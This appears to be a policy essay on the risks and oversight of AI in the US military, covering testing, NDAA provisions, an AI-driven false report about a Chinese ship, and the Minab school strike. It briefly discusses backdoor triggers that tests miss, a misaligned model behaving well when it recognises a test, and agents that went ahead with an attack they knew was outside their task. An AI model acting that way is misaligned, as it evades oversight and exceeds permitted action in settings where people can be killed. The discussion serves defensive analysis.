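Testing can estimate how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. If it completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a failure, officials can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. Even that rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and sent it tens of millions of prompts in five months. At one failure per 1,000 prompts, 30 million prompts would produce 30,000 failures.

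Tests are much worse at finding deliberate tampering. Suppose an attacker has made a model give bad advice whenever it reads a certain pair of words. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs, so a million random tests would have a 0.25% chance of including the right one. A misaligned model might also behave well because it recognises a military exercise as a test. Officers could make this less likely by rerunning real past cases with the names and dates changed.

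Since tests will miss some faults, planners also have to limit the damage a faulty model can do. They can restrict which files it may read or change, keep records of its actions where it cannot edit them, and have another developer's model review its work. If the two models disagree, a person reviews the case. If they agree, the work may still be wrong, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

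American law addresses some of these risks. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026 is the latest completed version of the annual defence policy law. Sections 1512 and 1513 call for a department-wide policy on securing AI systems and security requirements for suppliers. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with exceptions for some research and national security work, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The ban lowers the risk that a hostile government has built a hidden fault into a model, but it does not cover American models that an intruder has altered.

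AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a new team that will assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team must assess major systems by 2028 and closes by 2030. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so some assessments may describe models that nobody uses any more.

### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

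A sound model can still do harm if people believe it too readily. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the evidence and found the report was wrong. One source said it "almost started a war".

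According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This second use may have been more dangerous, because an official format makes an odd claim that people would doubt in a chat window look as though somebody has already checked it.

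Much about the case is still unknown, including what the ship was carrying, whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

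Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot correctly flags 99% of those ships but also flags 1% of the rest. Only about one flagged ship in 100 would be carrying nuclear components. Such a warning would justify re-examining the evidence, but it would be a very poor reason to board a Chinese ship.

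Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Some officials also said AI had added to the pressure to produce reports quickly. A useful standard would require little extra work. Analysts would mark the claims in each report that came from AI and attach the original evidence. For anything that could lead to the use of force, a second analyst would study the evidence without seeing the AI's answer. This might take a few hours, but there is usually enough time when the report concerns a ship at sea.

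### What is known about the Minab strike

AI's role in the bombing of an Iranian school is harder to establish. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children, though other counts differ slightly.

The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility, and American records still listed it that way. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The imagery was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

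An unpublished Pentagon inquiry found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm also contributed. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than these findings, in which over-reliance on AI was one of several causes.

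Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The software may have made its own error or only passed on the old database entry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but nobody has said publicly how long that person looked at the recommendation. It is also unclear whether commanders used an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

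Bad records can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty map information. But AI greatly increases the number of targets that people must check. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 430 a day. If an analyst needs four hours to check one target properly, checking them all would take about 215 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

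Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says that targeting declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the job. What investigators call over-reliance on AI may therefore be partly due to a shortage of targeting specialists to question it.

### What commanders should keep for themselves

Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not specify how much time or information a person needs. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. An officer who approves a target every minute complies with the wording of such a rule without exercising much judgment.

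Commanders could draw firmer limits by asking whether an action is reversible and whether the enemy can influence the model's inputs. An agent that defends a network might be allowed to isolate a suspicious computer without approval, because a fast response matters and a technician can reconnect the computer later. It should not be free to attack a foreign server that appears responsible, since an enemy could have planted the evidence. Warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades, but these use narrow software for one job in a small area, so their record is weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would handle a wider task.

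Agents raise a further problem because they look for their own way to do a job. Sue Ghosh Stricklett, writing for RealClearDefense, asks what must happen when an agent's solution requires permission that nobody has granted. The agent should stop and ask, but a written instruction to do so is not enough, because OpenAI's agents went ahead with an attack in July even though they had identified it as outside their task. If a supply agent has no permission to commandeer civilian trucks, the network should prevent it from issuing the order.

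Nuclear weapons call for the strictest limits on the use of AI. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make some decisions more rational, but worry that a model with uneven abilities would overlook things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI programmed to treat opponents as perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary might also manipulate the model.

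In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, as well as carrying them out. This goes further than promising that a person will give the order to launch, which governments find fairly easy to do. The broader commitment matters because a president with sole authority to launch may still have only a few minutes to act on a warning produced by AI.

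The United States uses two kinds of sensor, satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack. Suppose that each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, independently of the other. Both would give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both, and once in 10,000 days misreads both sets as showing an attack. A confirmed false alarm would then occur about every 27 years. At least one source of warning should therefore not depend on the model, however well it performs in tests. This would also protect against a thief who used a stolen copy of the model to find data that it would misread as an attack.

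### What defence institutions have done

Congress has told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, must meet every quarter and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its duties include forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress and proposing ways to reduce the risks.

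Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that the act does not define AGI, although an earlier version did. Without a definition, the committee avoids a long argument but has no set point at which AGI plans would take effect. It could instead name specific abilities, such as carrying out a month of AI research without help, and say what the Pentagon would do when a model showed them.

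Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and say that many aim to speed up adoption. Others protect the ability to find faults. Section 1534 sets up a task force on safe environments for experimenting with AI, and section 1507 bars the Pentagon from abolishing certain teams that attack its own networks to find weaknesses, unless it first gives Congress a formal certification.

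The act for 2027 was still under negotiation in mid-October. The House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft is also intended to force its release. But the Pentagon could delay the House deadline, because the 30 days would not begin until it declared the inquiry finished. A Pentagon spokesperson called the inquiry ongoing, although officials said privately that it had been nearly complete for months.

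America's allies have mostly written principles and internal rules. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2024 Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that makes senior officers responsible for the risks. Allied forces that rely on American models can also be cut off by Washington overnight, as the June export order showed, and no internal rule can solve that problem.

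China has said since 2021 that people should keep control of weapons that use AI. But in 2024 it declined to endorse an international blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported. The blueprint called for human control over nuclear decisions, which Xi accepted in talks with Biden two months later. China may have objected to other parts of the document, or it may prefer to make such promises directly to the United States.

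### The cost of waiting

Holding back on military AI out of caution can also lead to deaths. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says that faster intelligence work with AI lets his forces carry out missions that would once have been impossible, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also warns that hostile groups are using simple AI tools to make digital information less trustworthy. A force without its own AI would still face that deception and would be slower to detect it.

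Hegseth's January 2026 strategy goes furthest in favouring speed. It aims to give the Pentagon's three million staff access to leading American models at every classification level. Wide access lets people discover uses that planners would not have thought of, but it also means an analyst with little training can enter secret intelligence into a chatbot, as happened at Bradley's command.

There is also a humanitarian case for adopting new tools quickly. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, cited an analysis that traced about half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. If people chose the wrong target 2% of the time in a campaign of 13,000 strikes a month, and a new tool would halve that rate, each week of delay would mean about 30 more strikes on the wrong target. If the tool instead raised the error rate to 3%, each week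 of early use would add the same number. The Pentagon has not published error rates that would show which case is closer to the truth, and these should be collected before any general decision to speed up or slow down.

Faster targeting also does not win wars by itself. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the commander of American forces in the region had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian summary of O'Connor's article. Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

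The argument for adopting AI quickly is strongest where mistakes are easy to reverse and the enemy will use AI regardless. Mitre wants military hackers to work with the most advanced models early to learn what the models can and cannot do. Much the same argument applies to logistics, maintenance and the search for flaws in the Pentagon's own software. People who use a model every day on such tasks are also more likely to notice when it starts behaving strangely than those in a force that waited for perfect assurance before using one.
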